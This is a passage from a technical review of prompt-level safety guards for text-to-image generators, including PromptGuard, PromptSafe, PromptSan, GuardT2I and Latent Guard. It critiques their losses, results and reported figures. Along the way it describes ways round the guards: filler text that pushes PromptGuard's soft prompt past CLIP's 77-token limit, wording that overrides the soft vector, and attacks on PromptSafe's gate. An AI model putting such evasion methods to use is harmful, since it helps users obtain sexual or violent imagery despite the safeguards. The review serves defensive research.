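where *c*_b is the prompt embedding with the soft vector included. This is the denoiser's ordinary training loss, except that only the soft vector can change.

For an unsafe prompt, the denoiser makes one prediction for the noisy safe twin and one for the noisy original, both with the soft vector appended. With *E*_safe and *E*_unsafe for the two squared errors, the loss is

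*L*_m = (1 − λ) · *E*_safe − λ · *E*_unsafe

A small error means that the denoiser, steered by this prompt, can recover the picture from noise. The loss therefore falls when the vector helps the denoiser recover the safe version and stops it from recovering the unsafe original. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the loss emphasizes pushing away from the unsafe original.

In the formulas that Yuan and colleagues print, each term is a sum of predicted noise minus a sum of actual noise, with no norm or square. Taken literally, this gives a grid of numbers rather than one number to minimise, and errors in opposite directions would cancel out. The formulas most plausibly mean squared error, which is the standard loss for a denoiser and fits the stated aim of moving predictions closer to one target and farther from the other.

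Even in this form, the second loss can be lower for a soft vector that leaves the denoiser unable to recover either picture than for a good one. Suppose λ is 0.7 and both errors start at 0.10. The loss is then 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.04. A good soft vector might lower the safe error to 0.05 and raise the unsafe one to 0.30, for a loss of −0.195. But a vector that raises both errors to 1.00 gets a loss of −0.40.

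When λ is above 0.5, raising both errors equally lowers the loss. At any λ above zero, the push-away term has no lower bound, because a squared error can grow without limit. Other parts of the method have to restrain it: the loss on harmless prompts penalises vectors that damage all outputs, training usually stops after about 1,000 steps, and a single vector can shift a frozen network's predictions only by a limited amount.

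### What a suffix can change in CLIP

Yuan and colleagues describe the soft prompt as moderating only the unsafe parts of a prompt while preserving the rest. CLIP's causal mask prevents it from doing this in the most direct way, by changing the encoder's output for the unsafe words. In "a painting of a nude woman", the output rows for all six words are identical with or without PromptGuard because the added vectors come after them. The suffix can affect only its own four rows, the end-of-text row and the padding rows that follow.

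The suppression must therefore happen in the denoiser, where cross-attention combines all 77 rows. The suffix and the rows after it contribute new values, which can pull the image toward clothing or a calmer scene. They also compete with the prompt's words for attention. If "nude" has a weight of 0.4 at some location in the image and the new rows double the softmax denominator, its weight falls to 0.2, so the word still contributes to the image, but half as strongly.

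This explanation is inferred from the mask rather than from measured attention weights. It makes PromptGuard's success somewhat surprising, because the masking tests by Yu and colleagues suggested that word rows normally dominate. The trained vectors must therefore produce unusually influential rows to overcome them.

A T5 encoder has no causal mask, so the same suffix could alter the row for "nude" itself. But the team's sexual-content vector for DeepFloyd IF, a generator that uses T5, achieved a smaller reduction in the unsafe ratio than the team saw on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best setting on DeepFloyd IF lowered the ratio from 45% to 21.5%.

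PromptGuard does not discuss what happens when a user's prompt leaves no room for the soft prompt. CLIP's input is fixed at 77 positions. The start and end markers take two, and the soft prompt needs four of the remaining 75. If the user's text fills all 75, and the software appends the vectors before trimming the end, it would remove the soft prompt and generate the image without protection. A user could cause this deliberately by adding harmless filler. Trimming the user's text to 71 tokens before appending the vectors would avoid the problem, though a long prompt would lose its last few words.

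### Results

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its sexual prompts came from NSFW-200, a set published with the SneakyPrompt attack. Prompts for the other categories came from I2P, after GPT-4o had sorted them into the new categories. The table gives unsafe ratios in per cent, as measured by MHSC, the classifier Wu and colleagues used as an independent check on POSI.

| Safeguard | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | CLIP score on COCO | Seconds per image |
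|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.17 | 30.00 | 36.17 | 19.50 | 26.52 | 1.38 |
| Safety checker | 15.67 | 25.33 | 32.17 | 16.17 | 26.46 | 1.39 |
| SLD, maximum | 36.33 | 9.67 | 37.33 | 8.33 | 24.31 | 7.06 |
| UCE | 1.83 | 8.17 | 29.83 | 7.83 | 25.35 | 6.03 |
| POSI | 45.17 | 18.50 | 34.67 | 13.17 | 25.00 | 6.15 |
| PromptGuard | 1.50 | 5.17 | 12.17 | 4.50 | 25.96 | 1.39 |

PromptGuard lowered the average unsafe ratio from 39.21% to 5.84%, and a second classifier gave a similar protected average of 6.18%. PromptGuard had the lowest ratio in every category. It only narrowly beat UCE on sexual prompts, but UCE and the other methods hardly affected political content.

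PromptGuard also did worst on political content, where about one in eight images was still unsafe. This category is unusually broad, since GPT-4o's sorting instructions put politicians, protests and ballot boxes in the same class as hateful symbols. A news service might not want a safeguard to suppress most of these, and tests on COCO's everyday scenes would not show whether PromptGuard had done so.

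PromptGuard's clearest advantage is speed. Its four extra vectors add almost no time to image generation, whereas POSI must run a language model first and takes 6.15 seconds per image. UCE's time is not a fair comparison because its code ran in a less optimised pipeline.

Yuan and colleagues overstate PromptGuard's results on harmless prompts. They write that it keeps the drop in CLIP score within 0.5 and scores higher than the other seven protection methods. The drop is 0.56, and three of those methods score higher: the safety checker, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SafeGen, which retrains part of the denoiser to remove sexual imagery. The drop is still modest, and smaller than POSI's 1.52.

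The team also tested PromptGuard on three sets of adversarial prompts. Two came from SneakyPrompt, which alters a prompt by trial and error until it passes a filter. One of these sets used natural words and the other used made-up words. The third set came from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that also uses made-up words. On average, 2.35% of PromptGuard's pictures were unsafe.

This result is encouraging, but the test is not severe. The MMA-Diffusion prompts all concern nudity, so the result for ordinary sexual prompts, 1.50%, is a better comparison than the overall average. These attacks also work by disguising a request from a filter, and PromptGuard has no filter. An attacker who knew about the soft prompt would instead look for wording strong enough to override it.

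### Uneven training

How well a single vector works varies a good deal with the training settings. The team trained each vector for 1,000 steps and appended only the one for the category being tested. This table gives the resulting unsafe ratios in per cent.

| λ | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.5 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
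| 0.3 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that values of 0.6 to 0.7 consistently work best. But the disturbing-content vector performed worst at 0.6, with an unsafe ratio of 21.0%, higher than the unprotected model's 19.5% in the main test. At 0.7, the ratio fell to 3.0%. The number of training steps also had an irregular effect. For sexual content, the ratio was 22.5% after 500 steps, 6.5% after 1,500, 11.0% after 2,500 and 2.5% after 3,000.

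Each ratio is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests about 200 images per setting. With a sample that size, the random choice of prompts could shift a ratio by several points, but it is very unlikely to explain a difference between 5% and 21%. The training is probably unstable, so an operator would have to train several vectors and test each before relying on one.

High values of λ can also damage harmless pictures, as expected from the arithmetic above. At λ = 0.7, the CLIP score on COCO fell to 23.84 with the sexual-content vector and 22.29 with the political one. But it stayed at about 26 with the vectors for violent and disturbing content, so the loss allows this damage but does not always cause it.

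Combining the vectors lowers the unsafe ratio. In a test of each vector across categories, the sexual, violent and disturbing vectors left unsafe ratios of 12%, 22% and 11% on their own categories, while the full soft prompt reached 1.50%, 5.17% and 4.50%. Political content barely improved, from 12.50% to 12.17%. The vectors are also not cleanly specialised, since the sexual-content vector left a lower unsafe ratio on violent prompts (15%) than the violence vector did (22%).

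An experiment with a fifth category, self-harm, gave a similar result.

| Soft prompt | Unsafe ratio on self-harm prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 44.50% |
| New self-harm vector alone | 23.50% |
| Original four vectors | 14.50% |
| All five vectors | 10.33% |

An operator can thus extend PromptGuard by training one vector and appending it to the rest. Surprisingly, four vectors trained on other content worked better than the one trained on self-harm. Self-harm may overlap with violent and disturbing content, or four vectors may have a stronger effect than one. Testing four vectors from the same category would help distinguish these explanations.

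The team acknowledges that it ran no large study with human judges, because it did not want to expose people to toxic pictures, so borderline cases and loss of visual quality remain poorly measured. It also acknowledges that the safety figures depend on automated classifiers, whose blind spots carry over into the results. Its suggestions for future work include soft prompts of different lengths and better tools than SDEdit for making the safe twins.

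### PromptSafe: matching the strength to the prompt

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, object that PromptGuard needs edited images for training and applies its soft prompt at full strength to every request. PromptSafe instead trains on pairs of texts and adjusts the strength to the risk.

GPT-4o writes a safe version of each unsafe prompt. Jing and colleagues keep a pair only if the two texts have a CLIP similarity of at least 0.7 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a safe image from the rewritten prompt. This left 572 pairs. They report a preparation time of 12 seconds, compared with 1,400 for PromptGuard's data, but the 12 seconds cover only the rewriting. At their own speed of 0.58 seconds per image, generating 572 images for the safety check would add more than five minutes. Preparation would still be faster than PromptGuard's, but by much less than the 116-fold reduction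 they report.

Training starts from random noise and involves no pictures. For the same noisy latent, the denoiser predicts the noise under the unsafe prompt (ε_m), under its safe version (ε_s) and under the unsafe prompt with the soft vector added (ε̃_m). The main loss is

max(0, ‖ε̃_m − ε_s‖² − ‖ε̃_m − ε_m‖² + *M*)

It pulls the third prediction toward the safe one and away from the unsafe one. The maximum keeps the loss from falling below zero, whereas PromptGuard's loss has no lower bound. If the margin *M* is 0.2 and the squared distances to the safe and unsafe predictions are 0.1 and 0.5, the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero and the pair contributes no gradient. A second loss keeps the soft vector from changing the predictions for prompts that are already safe.

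This design trains the soft prompt to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting. The target for each unsafe prompt is the denoiser's output for GPT-4o's version, so the soft prompt is also trained to reproduce that version's omissions and oversights. PromptGuard's edited images at least show directly which content to keep and which to remove.

PromptSafe uses a small classifier built on CLIP to estimate each prompt's toxicity, γ, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the soft vectors by γ before adding them. The average estimate was 0.99 for unsafe prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones, so most harmless prompts receive a very weak soft prompt.

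Jing and colleagues ran both systems on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with one vector for each of the four categories.

| Safeguard | Average unsafe ratio | Political | CLIP score on COCO 2017 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.19% | 32.84% | 26.56 | 0.58 |
| PromptGuard | 6.22% | 10.95% | 25.75 | 0.59 |
| PromptSafe | 2.36% | 4.48% | 26.30 | 0.58 |

PromptSafe places its vectors before the user's words, where a causal encoder allows them to influence every word row. This might explain some of the improvement on political content, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of placement. The description of the method is also inconsistent, because the vectors join the token embeddings in training, but the inference formula attaches them to the encoder's output, where they could not change any word row.

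PromptSafe's gate does more to preserve harmless images than its soft prompt's training does. With the gate switched off, the CLIP score fell from 26.34 to 22.55, far below PromptGuard's. The gate's training examples of harmless text came partly from COCO 2017 captions, the same collection that supplied the harmless test prompts. PromptSafe lowered the CLIP score by 0.26 on COCO 2017, but by 0.65 on COCO 2014 and 0.44 on T2I-Eval. PromptGuard lowered it by 1.08 on both COCO 2014 and T2I-Eval, so PromptSafe keeps its advantage, but the COCO 2017 result overstates how well it preserves harmless images.

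The gate is also a new point of attack. In one test, the team made small changes to the vector the gate reads, chosen to mislead it. The gate's accuracy on unsafe prompts dropped from 99% to 70%, and the share of unsafe pictures rose from 6.25% to 11%. Harmless pictures also got worse, because the gate now assigned them higher toxicity. A user who can only type prompts cannot edit that vector and would have to find words with the same effect. Against CogMorph and RT-Attack, two published attacks that work through wording, PromptSafe let through about 1% or less.

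### PromptSan: changing only flagged prompts

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods under the name PromptSan. Both first run a small classifier on the text encoder's output. If the prompt passes, PromptSan leaves it unchanged.

The first method, PromptSan-Modify, computes a correction for each flagged prompt. With *p* for the classifier's estimate that the prompt is harmful, it defines the loss *L* = −log(1 − *p*) and calculates how strongly *L* responds to each token's vector. It then changes only the most sensitive vectors, in up to ten small steps of the form

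*e* ← *e* − η · ∂*L*/∂*e*

where *e* is a token's vector and η the step size. The result is an edited prompt embedding rather than a new sentence. Unlike PromptGuard's suffix, this method can change the row for "nude" directly.

But its goal is to satisfy a text classifier, and a prompt may pass the classifier and still produce a harmful picture. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the method unsuitable where speed matters.

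PromptSan-Suffix optimises its suffixes in advance. It trains a suffix of 20 vectors for each type of harm, and the classifier selects the matching suffix when a request arrives. During training, an image classifier classifies images generated with the current suffix and identifies the ten vectors that most affect its output. The text classifier then determines how to change those ten.

The image classifier therefore determines which vectors to update, but not the direction of the update. The update doesn't directly reward safer images, so training could in principle produce a suffix that misleads the text classifier, much as an adversarial prompt does. This may have happened in an experiment that combined the two methods. Adding the suffix and then running PromptSan-Modify left far more nudity than using the suffix alone, and the team suspects that the suffix had misled the classifier about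 the original prompt.

On the I2P prompts, the NudeNet classifier found 659 exposed body parts, including feet and armpits, in the unprotected model's pictures. Under the same conditions, it found 43 with PromptSan-Modify, 38 with PromptSan-Suffix and 79 with ESD. The suffix result deserves somewhat less weight because the team chose the number of vectors to update by testing four values on I2P itself. The other three values left between 81 and 136 detections. These counts cover only nudity, and the evidence for violence and other content consists of example pictures.

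For harmless prompts, the team reports a CLIP score of 30.70 on COCO but no figure for the unprotected model, so readers can't judge the loss. To limit damage, PromptSan takes effect only after the first fifth of the denoising steps, because earlier intervention reduced detail and much later intervention left nudity in place. The training formula also implies that the suffix enters before the encoder, in which case 20 vectors would use more than a quarter of CLIP's 75 text positions.

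PromptSafe and PromptSan each use a classifier to limit their effect on harmless prompts. If the classifier misses an unsafe prompt, PromptSafe adds only a weak soft prompt and PromptSan adds nothing, whereas PromptGuard still applies all four vectors at full strength.

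## GuardT2I: decoding the encoder's output back into text

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) presented *GuardT2I* at NeurIPS as a defence against adversarial prompts. The system translates a prompt's embedding back into English and compares the result with what the user typed. It refuses the request if the translation contains a forbidden word or differs too much from the prompt.

Adversarial prompts work because the text encoder gives them an embedding similar to that of an explicit request. Yang and colleagues therefore expected that a language model trained to turn embeddings back into text would produce the explicit request. In one of their examples, the model decoded a jumble of fragments such as "womenofwhsomething" into "A completely naked woman".

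Zhang and colleagues group GuardT2I with POSI because both turn a prompt into different text. POSI sends its new text to the generator, while GuardT2I uses its text only to decide whether to let the original prompt through unchanged or refuse it and return no picture.

### Training the decoder

The decoder is a language model with 24 transformer blocks and 434 million parameters. Yang and colleagues started from a publicly available model that predicts each word from the words before it. They added a cross-attention layer to every block so that the prediction also depends on a prompt embedding.

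For training data, they drew 10 million captions at random from LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million captions for images on the web. They ran each caption through the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained the decoder to recover the caption from the resulting embedding. For a caption with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and embedding *e*, the loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₀, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; *e*)

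where *y*₀ is a start marker, *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token, and the sum runs over all *n* positions. If the decoder gives every token of a ten-token caption a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 6.93.

During training, the decoder predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones. This technique, called teacher forcing, prevents an early mistake from affecting the rest of the caption. In use, the decoder has no correct text to work from, so it predicts each token from those it has already generated, keeping the four most likely sequences at each step.

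The team deliberately left the captions unfiltered so that the decoder would learn explicit vocabulary. Training used no adversarial prompts and no labels marking captions as safe or unsafe. It took about 768 GPU-hours on NVIDIA RTX 4090 cards, or 32 days on a single card.

The paper's description of the cross-attention probably swaps the queries with the keys and values. It uses the embedding as the queries, but in a standard text decoder the words being written supply the queries and the encoder's output supplies the keys and values. The printed version would produce one result per row of the embedding instead of one per word. The paper also writes the embedding as a single vector, although Stable Diffusion passes on 77 rows, so it is unclear whether the decoder reads the rows for individual words or only a summary of the prompt.

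### Two checks on the decoded text

The first check, the Verbalizer, looks for any of 25 listed words in the decoded text. If it finds none, an existing sentence-similarity model turns the user's prompt and the decoded text into vectors, and GuardT2I refuses the prompt if their cosine similarity is below a threshold the operator chooses.

Harmless captions usually survive the round trip well, as these examples from the paper show.

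| User's prompt | Decoded text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat. | The same sentence | 1.00 |
| Various types of bread and pastries on a plate | The same phrase with an extra "on" at the end | 0.99 |
| an image of a birthday gift certificate | an image of a gift certificate for a birthday | 0.98 |
| A rose pattern with many different flowers. | The same sentence with "and roses" added | 0.98 |
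| The view from a porch on a house with mountains in the background. | A similar phrase that repeats "of a house" and "with mountains" | 0.90 |

The paper compares these with seven adversarial prompts, whose similarity scores range from 0.01 to 0.37. The decoded text for each of the seven also contained a listed word.

An operator can add words to the list at any time without retraining the decoder, which Yang and colleagues present as one of the system's main strengths. The printed list they tested covers only sexual content and has no words for violence, self-harm or hatred, although their diagram of the system shows "blood" as an entry. The list includes "unsensored", a misspelling that would not match "uncensored". It also includes "breast", so a literal match would reject a prompt for grilled chicken breast.

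### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on six sets of unsafe prompts. Four came from the attacks SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, the last two of which search for prompts that still work on a generator after concept erasure. The other two were I2P and a set of 200 sexual prompts from I2P. They compared GuardT2I with five text filters, of which OpenAI's moderation service had the highest average AUROC. All figures are percentages.

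| Unsafe prompts | GuardT2I, AUROC | OpenAI, AUROC | GuardT2I, false positives at 95% detection | OpenAI, false positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86 | 98.50 | 6.50 | 4.40 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86 | 73.02 | 6.59 | 40.20 |
| I2P, sexual | 93.05 | 91.93 | 25.50 | 35.50 |
| I2P, all | 92.56 | 84.60 | 34.96 | 59.09 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.91 | 99.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| P4D | 98.36 | 95.68 | 41.67 | 25.42 |
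| Average | 96.77 | 90.51 | 19.26 | 27.55 |

GuardT2I had a better average than OpenAI's filter on both measures. Its clearest advantage was on MMA-Diffusion's made-up words, where OpenAI's filter performed poorly. On SneakyPrompt and P4D, OpenAI's filter raised fewer false alarms.

The paper's text gives GuardT2I's average AUROC as 98.36% and the average attack success rate as 8.75%, but both figures are for P4D alone. The averages in the paper's table are 96.77% and 11.68%. The table also gives OpenAI's average AUROC as 91.51%, but its six values average 90.51%.

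In another passage, Yang and colleagues give GuardT2I's false positive rate as 18.39% and describe it as 89.23% lower than the best rival's average. Both numbers come from an earlier version of the paper, which used only four test sets and gave OpenAI's average as 34.80%. GuardT2I's rate was in fact 47% lower than OpenAI's, and 89.23% is how much higher OpenAI's rate was than GuardT2I's. With all six sets, GuardT2I's false positive rate is 30% lower than OpenAI's.

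GuardT2I's two figures for P4D, an AUROC of 98.36% and a false positive rate of 41.67% when catching 95% of the prompts, also conflict. If the detector needs that false positive rate to catch 95%, it catches less than 95% at every lower rate. That removes at least 0.05 × 0.4167, or about 2.1 percentage points, from the area under the curve, so the AUROC could be at most about 97.9%. Unless a large block of prompts had exactly the same score, one of the two figures is wrong. Without P4D, the average false positive rate would be 14.78%.

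A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe and resemble those in I2P. At the setting that catches 95 of the unsafe prompts, GuardT2I would also block 34.96% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 3,461. Fewer than 3% of the blocked prompts would be unsafe. Few services could accept so many false alarms, so an operator would have to let more unsafe prompts through.

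Yang and colleagues compared GuardT2I with safeguards that act on the denoiser at a more practical false positive rate of 5%, which would block 495 harmless prompts in the same example. Attacks succeeded 11.68% of the time on average against GuardT2I, compared with 61.86% for ESD and 64.73% for the strong version of SLD. The choice of attacks favours GuardT2I, because two of the five test sets, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, were designed to defeat concept erasure. The difference was much smaller on the sexual prompts from I2P, where attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time against GuardT2I and 30.12% against SLD. SLD also still generates an image, whereas GuardT2I blocks the prompts it flags.

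Attackers who knew how GuardT2I worked succeeded at most 16% of the time, or 24% with doubled effort.

GuardT2I doesn't change the images generated from prompts it accepts. The paper reports a CLIP score of 0.1502 and an FID of 52.10, compared with 0.1501 and 49.24 for ESD. These figures mostly reflect Stable Diffusion itself, and they don't measure how often GuardT2I refuses harmless prompts, which is its main drawback for harmless users. The false positive rate does measure this, but it depends heavily on which harmless prompts the test includes.

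### What a failed reconstruction detects

Yang and colleagues argue that decoding shows what the user really wants, but their separate tests of the two checks give that claim only limited support. The table shows AUROC in per cent for the four sets used in these tests.

| Unsafe prompts | Both checks | Word list alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86 | 80.20 | 97.17 |
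| SneakyPrompt | 97.86 | 53.30 | 97.39 |
| I2P, sexual | 93.05 | 53.25 | 91.42 |
| I2P, all | 92.56 | 51.85 | 92.41 |
| Average | 95.58 | 59.65 | 94.60 |

If decoding regularly turned disguised requests into explicit ones, the word list should have caught many of them. The list gives a yes or a no, and for such a detector the AUROC has a simple form. With *h* for the share of unsafe prompts that it flags and *f* for the share of harmless ones,

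AUROC = (1 + *h* − *f*) / 2

On MMA-Diffusion, the word list's AUROC of 80.20% means *h* is about 60 percentage points higher than *f*. The gap is less than 7 points on SneakyPrompt and the sexual I2P prompts, and less than 4 points on I2P as a whole. If the list flags almost no harmless captions, the decoder wrote a listed word for roughly 60% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts but for only a small minority of the prompts in the other sets.

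The short list explains part of this. It could not flag even a faithful description of violence, which matters for I2P as a whole. But that gap doesn't explain the results on the 200 sexual prompts or on SneakyPrompt, which also aims at pictures that a safety filter would block. The decoder may have described their content in words that were not on the list, or it may have missed the content. The paper's examples don show which happened, because the list flagged the decoded text of all seven adversarial prompts in the paper. These examples also make explicit translations look much more typical than they were.

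Most of the detection therefore comes from the similarity check, which flags a prompt when the decoder fails to reproduce it. A failed reconstruction shows that the prompt differs from the captions the decoder was trained on. This may indicate an attack, but it does not show whether the content is sexual, violent or harmless.

GuardT2I depends on its decoder being unable to reproduce adversarial strings. A perfect decoder would return such a string exactly as the attacker typed it, and the similarity between the prompt and the decoded text would be 1. GuardT2I catches the string because its decoder learned from captions and turns every input into something like a caption. The training data contains no adversarial examples, and this helps, because a decoder that had learned to reproduce them would make GuardT2I worse at detecting them.

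The choice of harmless test prompts makes the scores harder to interpret. According to the earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues took these prompts from the part of LAION-COCO that they had not used to train the decoder. The harmless prompts therefore come from the same collection as the training data, while the unsafe prompts come from elsewhere. A system could score well on this test by separating LAION-COCO captions from all other text, even if it had learned nothing about unsafe content.

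This could also explain why GuardT2I did similarly well across different kinds of harm. Its AUROC exceeded 90% for each of five further categories in I2P, while some rival filters fell to around 50%. Yang and colleagues credit the language model's broad knowledge. But people wrote the I2P prompts for image generators, often with artists' names and strings of stylistic terms, so the prompts differ from captions whatever their subject. A detector that responded to writing style would also do similarly well across categories. The paper reports no test on harmless prompts written by the same kind of users, which would have been a better control.

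A translation can differ greatly from the user's words. In one example, the prompt described a woman in shorts sitting cross-legged on a chair, in the style of a named illustrator. The decoder described her as nude, and the similarity between the prompt and the translation was 0.37. The paper counts this as a successful detection of an adversarial prompt.

The prompt's embedding may lean toward nudity, like that of the phrase "japanese body" in tests by Schramowski and colleagues. In that case, GuardT2I was right to flag the prompt, because the generator might have drawn a nude. Alternatively, the decoder's output may be wrong. Counting the nude pictures that the prompt produces would help distinguish these explanations, but neither would show that the user wanted a nude. At best, decoding shows what an embedding resembles, which helps predict the picture but is unreliable evidence of the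 user's intent.

### Plain requests and rare words

GuardT2I relies on failed reconstruction to detect unsafe prompts, so it should have trouble with those written in plain English. The decoder should reproduce "a naked man on a beach" almost perfectly, so the prompt would pass the similarity check and only the word list could stop it. The list would catch "naked", but a simple keyword filter on the original prompt would do the same without a decoder. The decoder should also accurately reproduce "a dead soldier in a pool of blood", which contains no listed word, so GuardT2I would probably let it through.

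Conversely, GuardT2I can flag harmless prompts with rare terms as possible attacks. The decoder may never have learned to write the name of a village, a chemical or a dance, so it replaces the name with something more common, which lowers the similarity between the prompt and the decoded text.

Yang and colleagues give four examples of failure, two of each type.

| User's prompt | What the decoder wrote | Similarity | Error |
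|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of Donald Trump in jail, described as a news photo | Nearly the same request | 0.74 | Accepted, though the team considers it unsafe |
| Thanos, a film villain, in the game *Grand Theft Auto* | Nearly the same request, with "thanos" in place of "auto" | 0.92 | Accepted, though the team considers it unsafe |
| A picture containing the words "malayalam" and "kavithakali" | Much the same phrase, but with "kavali" twice in place of the two words | 0.69 | Refused, though harmless |
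| The cover of a work on criminological theory and its consequences | A garbled phrase about theory and "criminal consequences" | 0.63 | Refused, though harmless |

No threshold could classify all four prompts correctly, because the two unsafe prompts have higher similarity scores than the two harmless ones. A threshold low enough to accept the book cover would still accept both unsafe prompts. Raising it above 0.92 would reject both, but it would also reject the harmless view from a porch, which scored 0.90.

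For the first two cases, the team suggests adding names such as "Donald Trump" to the word list. This would work, but the name is already in the user's prompt, so an ordinary keyword filter could do the same. Adding the name would also block every harmless picture of Trump. The Thanos example also raises the question of what counts as unsafe. The team calls a film villain in a video game "fake news" and shocking content, but many services would have no reason to refuse it.

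The team considers false alarms over rare terms less harmful because the generator would struggle to draw those terms anyway. This is plausible for a picture that must contain an exact written word. The argument is weaker when the rare term is one detail in a larger scene, because the user would otherwise have received most of what they asked for. Malayalam is also the main language of Kerala, an Indian state with more than 30 million people. If unusual vocabulary triggers refusals, people who write about places, languages and subjects rarely mentioned in English web captions will be refused more often.

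The decoded text is meant to explain each refusal, and it does when it contains a listed word. An operator who sees "A completely naked woman" beside a meaningless string can understand the decision and learn something about the attack. When the similarity check causes the refusal, the explanation may be only a garbled sentence about criminal theory, which shows that the decoder failed but gives no reason to think the prompt was harmful. Since the similarity check causes most refusals, many would have explanations like this.

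### Speed

GuardT2I takes 0.059 seconds per prompt on an NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics card. The decoder takes 0.033 seconds of that and the similarity model 0.026. In the same test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 17.8 seconds to run 50 generation steps, or about 0.36 seconds per step.

The check needs only the prompt embedding, so it can run in parallel with the denoiser. On these figures, it would finish before the first denoising step. A harmless request would take no longer than usual, and the system could stop an unsafe one before doing much computation on it.

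Yang and colleagues describe GuardT2I as about 300 times faster than Stable Diffusion's safety checker. That comparison includes the 17.8 seconds the generator needs to make a picture for the checker to examine. The checker itself takes 0.129 seconds, about twice as long as GuardT2I. The 300-fold figure is the relevant one for a service that wants to stop unsafe requests early, but most of that speedup comes from checking before the picture is generated.

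Running GuardT2I in parallel also requires spare hardware. Its two models have 538 million parameters in total, more than half of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 1,016 million. PromptGuard, by comparison, adds four vectors.

### Later systems that skip the translation

Later guards have read the generator's internal vectors without turning them into sentences, and no published system appears to have developed GuardT2I's decoder further. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the encoder's final output is a poor place to look for unsafe content, because by that stage the encoder has mixed the harmful part of a prompt with the rest. For example, the summary vectors of "A woman stands on the beach, facing the sea" and the same sentence about a naked woman can be close together, even though only the second leads to a nude picture.

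GuardT2I's training loss could make this problem worse because it weights every token equally. Leaving out "naked" raises the loss about as much as leaving out "sea", although only the first omission matters for safety. If the decoder did leave out "naked", its text would contain nothing from the list and would still be fairly similar to the prompt, so the prompt might pass both checks.

How much this criticism applies depends on the decoder's input. If the decoder receives all 77 rows of the prompt embedding, the row for "naked" is still available as a separate vector. Wang and colleagues' evidence concerns only the summary vector, and part of it is a two-dimensional map on which safe and unsafe prompts overlap. Points that overlap there may still be separable in the full 768-dimensional space. Qi and colleagues in fact built SafeGuider's classifier on the end-of-text row, and later compared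 it with GuardT2I and other filters.

AEIOU works at an earlier stage than GuardT2I, on the individual attention heads, which carry out self-attention in parallel in each layer of the encoder. For each head, Wang and colleagues use examples of safe and unsafe prompts to find the direction in which the two groups differ, then measure how far a new prompt points in that direction. They found that some heads separated violent prompts from harmless ones, while others worked better for sexual or hateful prompts. Unlike GuardT2I, this method needs examples of unsafe prompts, but it measures unsafe content more directly than checking for a failed reconstruction does. Wang and colleagues report over 95% accuracy on all their datasets.

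Wang and colleagues also warn that much of this research centres on the first generation of Stable Diffusion and that its findings may not hold for newer encoders. GuardT2I's published results cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its decoder was trained on the output of one text encoder, so a generator with a different encoder would need a new decoder. For a model with two encoders, such as Flux.1, the decoder would have to process both outputs or miss some of the information that guides the image.

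*InGuard* (2026) describes a more recent guard for a wider range of generators, covering five open models that include Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.2. It classifies each prompt by risk, blocks the most dangerous, and steers other risky ones toward a safe picture that keeps the original idea. It lets the remaining prompts through but checks the latent during denoising, and can stop an unsafe picture with at least half of the steps still to run. On the RevGen benchmark, its safety rate was between 97.9% and 98.8%. This can't be compared with GuardT2I's results because the prompts, generators and measures all differ. But the check during denoising covers a case GuardT2I cannot handle, when neither the prompt nor its embedding indicates what the denoiser will produce.

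## SafeGuider: classifying the encoder's output and repairing only flagged prompts

SafeGuider classifies the prompt embedding directly, without first decoding it into text as GuardT2I does. It uses only the embedding's row for the end-of-text token. Prompts that pass go to the denoiser unchanged. SafeGuider removes words from flagged prompts until the classifier accepts what is left, so the user still receives a picture.

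### Latent Guard: a blacklist of meanings

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) present *Latent Guard* as the first system to look for forbidden content in text embeddings. An ordinary blacklist blocks any prompt that contains a listed word, so a list with "murder" on it misses a prompt that describes a killing in other words. Latent Guard keeps the list but checks prompts against it by meaning instead of spelling.

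The team made training data by having Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, write prompts for 578 harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt without the harmful content. For "murder", a pair might be "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". The training set has 32,528 harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones.

The text encoder stays frozen. A small trained layer on top of it, with 1.3 million parameters, takes the prompt embedding and the embedding of one concept. It uses cross-attention, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the prompt, so it can give more weight to the rows of the prompt embedding that relate to the concept. It outputs one vector for the prompt, *h*_p, and one for the concept, *h*_c. The same prompt gets a different vector for each concept on the list.

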